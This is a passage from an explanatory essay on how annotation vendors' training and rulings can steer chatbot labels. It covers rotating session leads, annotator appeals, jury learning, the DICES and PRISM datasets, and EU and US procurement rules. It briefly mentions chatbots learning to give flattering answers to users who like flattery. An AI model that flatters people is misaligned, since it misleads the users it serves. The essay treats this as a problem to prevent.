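If one person leads every session, their outlook can affect every ruling. Suppose each possible lead would shift annotators' choices on ambiguous items by 40 percentage points, with equal chances of shifting them towards agreeable or blunt answers. With one lead, the labels end up 40 points from an even split. If four leads each handle a quarter of the items, their biases partly cancel out, and the average distance from an even split falls to 15 points.

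The benefit will be smaller if the same manager trained all four leads, and it could disappear if the vendor chose them for their views. The client can address this by having its own staff, or people from another vendor, lead some sessions.

It is best to change leads from the start, because Sherif found that first suggestions can be hard to replace. Different leads may contradict each other and confuse annotators, but a shared log limits this because a lead who wants to reverse a ruling has to do so in writing.

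### A way for annotators to question a ruling

Annotators usually take their questions to reviewers and team leads, who may have made the ruling they are asking about. The client can instead let annotators contact its own staff directly, allow anonymous objections and pay for the time spent writing them. Annotators should also be able to read the whole log of rulings, since they can't see patterns across rulings from their own tasks alone.

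The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, and 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Such workers probably have questions but may not feel able to ask them. Median pay was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and the union warns that restrictive non-disclosure agreements can make workers afraid to speak up. The survey wasn't about disputed rulings, and its respondents may not be typical of annotators elsewhere.

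The client's contract with the vendor could allow annotators to discuss the project with the client and forbid the vendor from punishing them for it. The client would then have to sort through many messages about pay and rejected tasks to find objections to rulings.

### Keeping disagreement instead of settling it

A client can avoid some rulings altogether by keeping every annotator's label and deciding later whose views to use. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method for doing this:

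1. Software learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item.
2. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women.
3. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description and predicts their labels.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict and shows how the jurors disagreed.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. Non-White people's share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of a large existing dataset, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. When the method predicted how individual jurors would rate comments, it was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

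The 14% figure shows that results depend on whose labels count, but not that the new classifications were better. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. A client could use this to check whether replacing one trainer's annotators with another's changes many results. But if everyone in the dataset has learned the same ruling, every possible jury will share the resulting bias.

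Two datasets preserve people's individual ratings of chatbots. DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains many people's safety ratings of the same conversations. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's ratings of chatbot answers to a survey of their backgrounds and preferences. DICES is better suited to measuring disagreement, because PRISM's participants held their own conversations and so judged different answers. To study a vendor's influence with such data, a client would also have to record who trained each annotator and which rulings the annotator had learned.

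Keeping disagreement can be expensive, because the client has to pay for many labels per item instead of one or a few.

The chatbot also has to give some answer. In the food truck case, it must either include the warnings or leave them out. If annotators split evenly, training leaves the chatbot's existing habit unchanged. Declining to make a ruling therefore preserves the habit from its earlier training rather than making the chatbot neutral.

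Sometimes the chatbot can satisfy both sides, for example by writing the letter and then offering to discuss savings. It could also adapt to each user's preferences, but then people who like flattery would get more of it. Some disagreements come from mistakes. If four annotators overlook a dangerous dose of medicine, the client should correct their labels rather than preserve them as a point of view. Someone has to separate mistakes from differences of opinion, and that person also has some influence over the labels.

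### Objections from vendors and clients

Waiting for the client's approval may delay a vendor's weekly deliveries, though annotators can usually set the affected items aside and continue with the others. This is harder early in a project, when many items raise new questions. During that period, the client could allow temporary rulings that expire unless it approves them within a few days.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A vendor may work for competing developers and consider its training methods valuable, while a client may not want thousands of contractors to know its plans. Recordings can also contain real users' conversations, such as those contractors review in Project Lily. The vendor can still share the rulings it makes for that client. Both sides could also agree to have an outside reviewer check the vendor's general training material and report only conflicts with the client's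 guidelines.

Clients hire vendors partly because they don't have time to manage annotators. But if a client approves the vendor's rulings without reading them, it may be worse off than with no approval process, because the vendor can truthfully say the client agreed.

These practices also give the client more power, which doesn't help users if the client wants a slanted chatbot. A single employee could act without permission, as happened with Grok's system prompt. Requiring two people to approve rulings on contested topics would make that harder. Publishing those rulings would let outsiders challenge the client's choices as well as the vendor's.

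### Legal and procurement duties

The closest legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's official text of *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage their data appropriately, including its annotation and labelling. Developers must also consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to a duty to think about validity. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires their technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant.

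Neither provision mentions a vendor's training material, calibration sessions or rulings. A developer might describe its written guidelines and leave out how the vendor taught them. Article 10 also focuses on biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, so it may not cover a preference for flattering answers.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. The duties also haven't taken effect yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

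The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate transparency rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a documentation form that developers can use to show compliance. A copy of the form from the compliance company Dastra includes a question about the "methods and resources used to annotate data". A developer could answer truthfully by naming its vendor and describing the task, without mentioning any rulings on how to interpret the guidelines. Authorities see the information intended for them only if the EU's AI Office requests it.

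US federal rules focus on the finished model. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Under the second principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer whose annotation vendor secretly steered the labels would not have encoded those judgments intentionally.

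Vought's memo requires agencies to request a model's usage policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, work done outside the United States, and the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The memo doesn't mention annotation or annotator training, so an agency might learn that some training took place abroad, but not what trainers taught the annotators. The bias tests could still reveal a political tilt in the finished model, whatever its cause. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

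*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates for the same principles in October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has taken a softer approach. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. The clause instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes bias materially worse.

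The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and its duties extend to some subcontractors. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. A vendor that labelled ordinary training data before the government bought the model would normally be exempt, but one that reviews government employees' conversations with the model could be covered.
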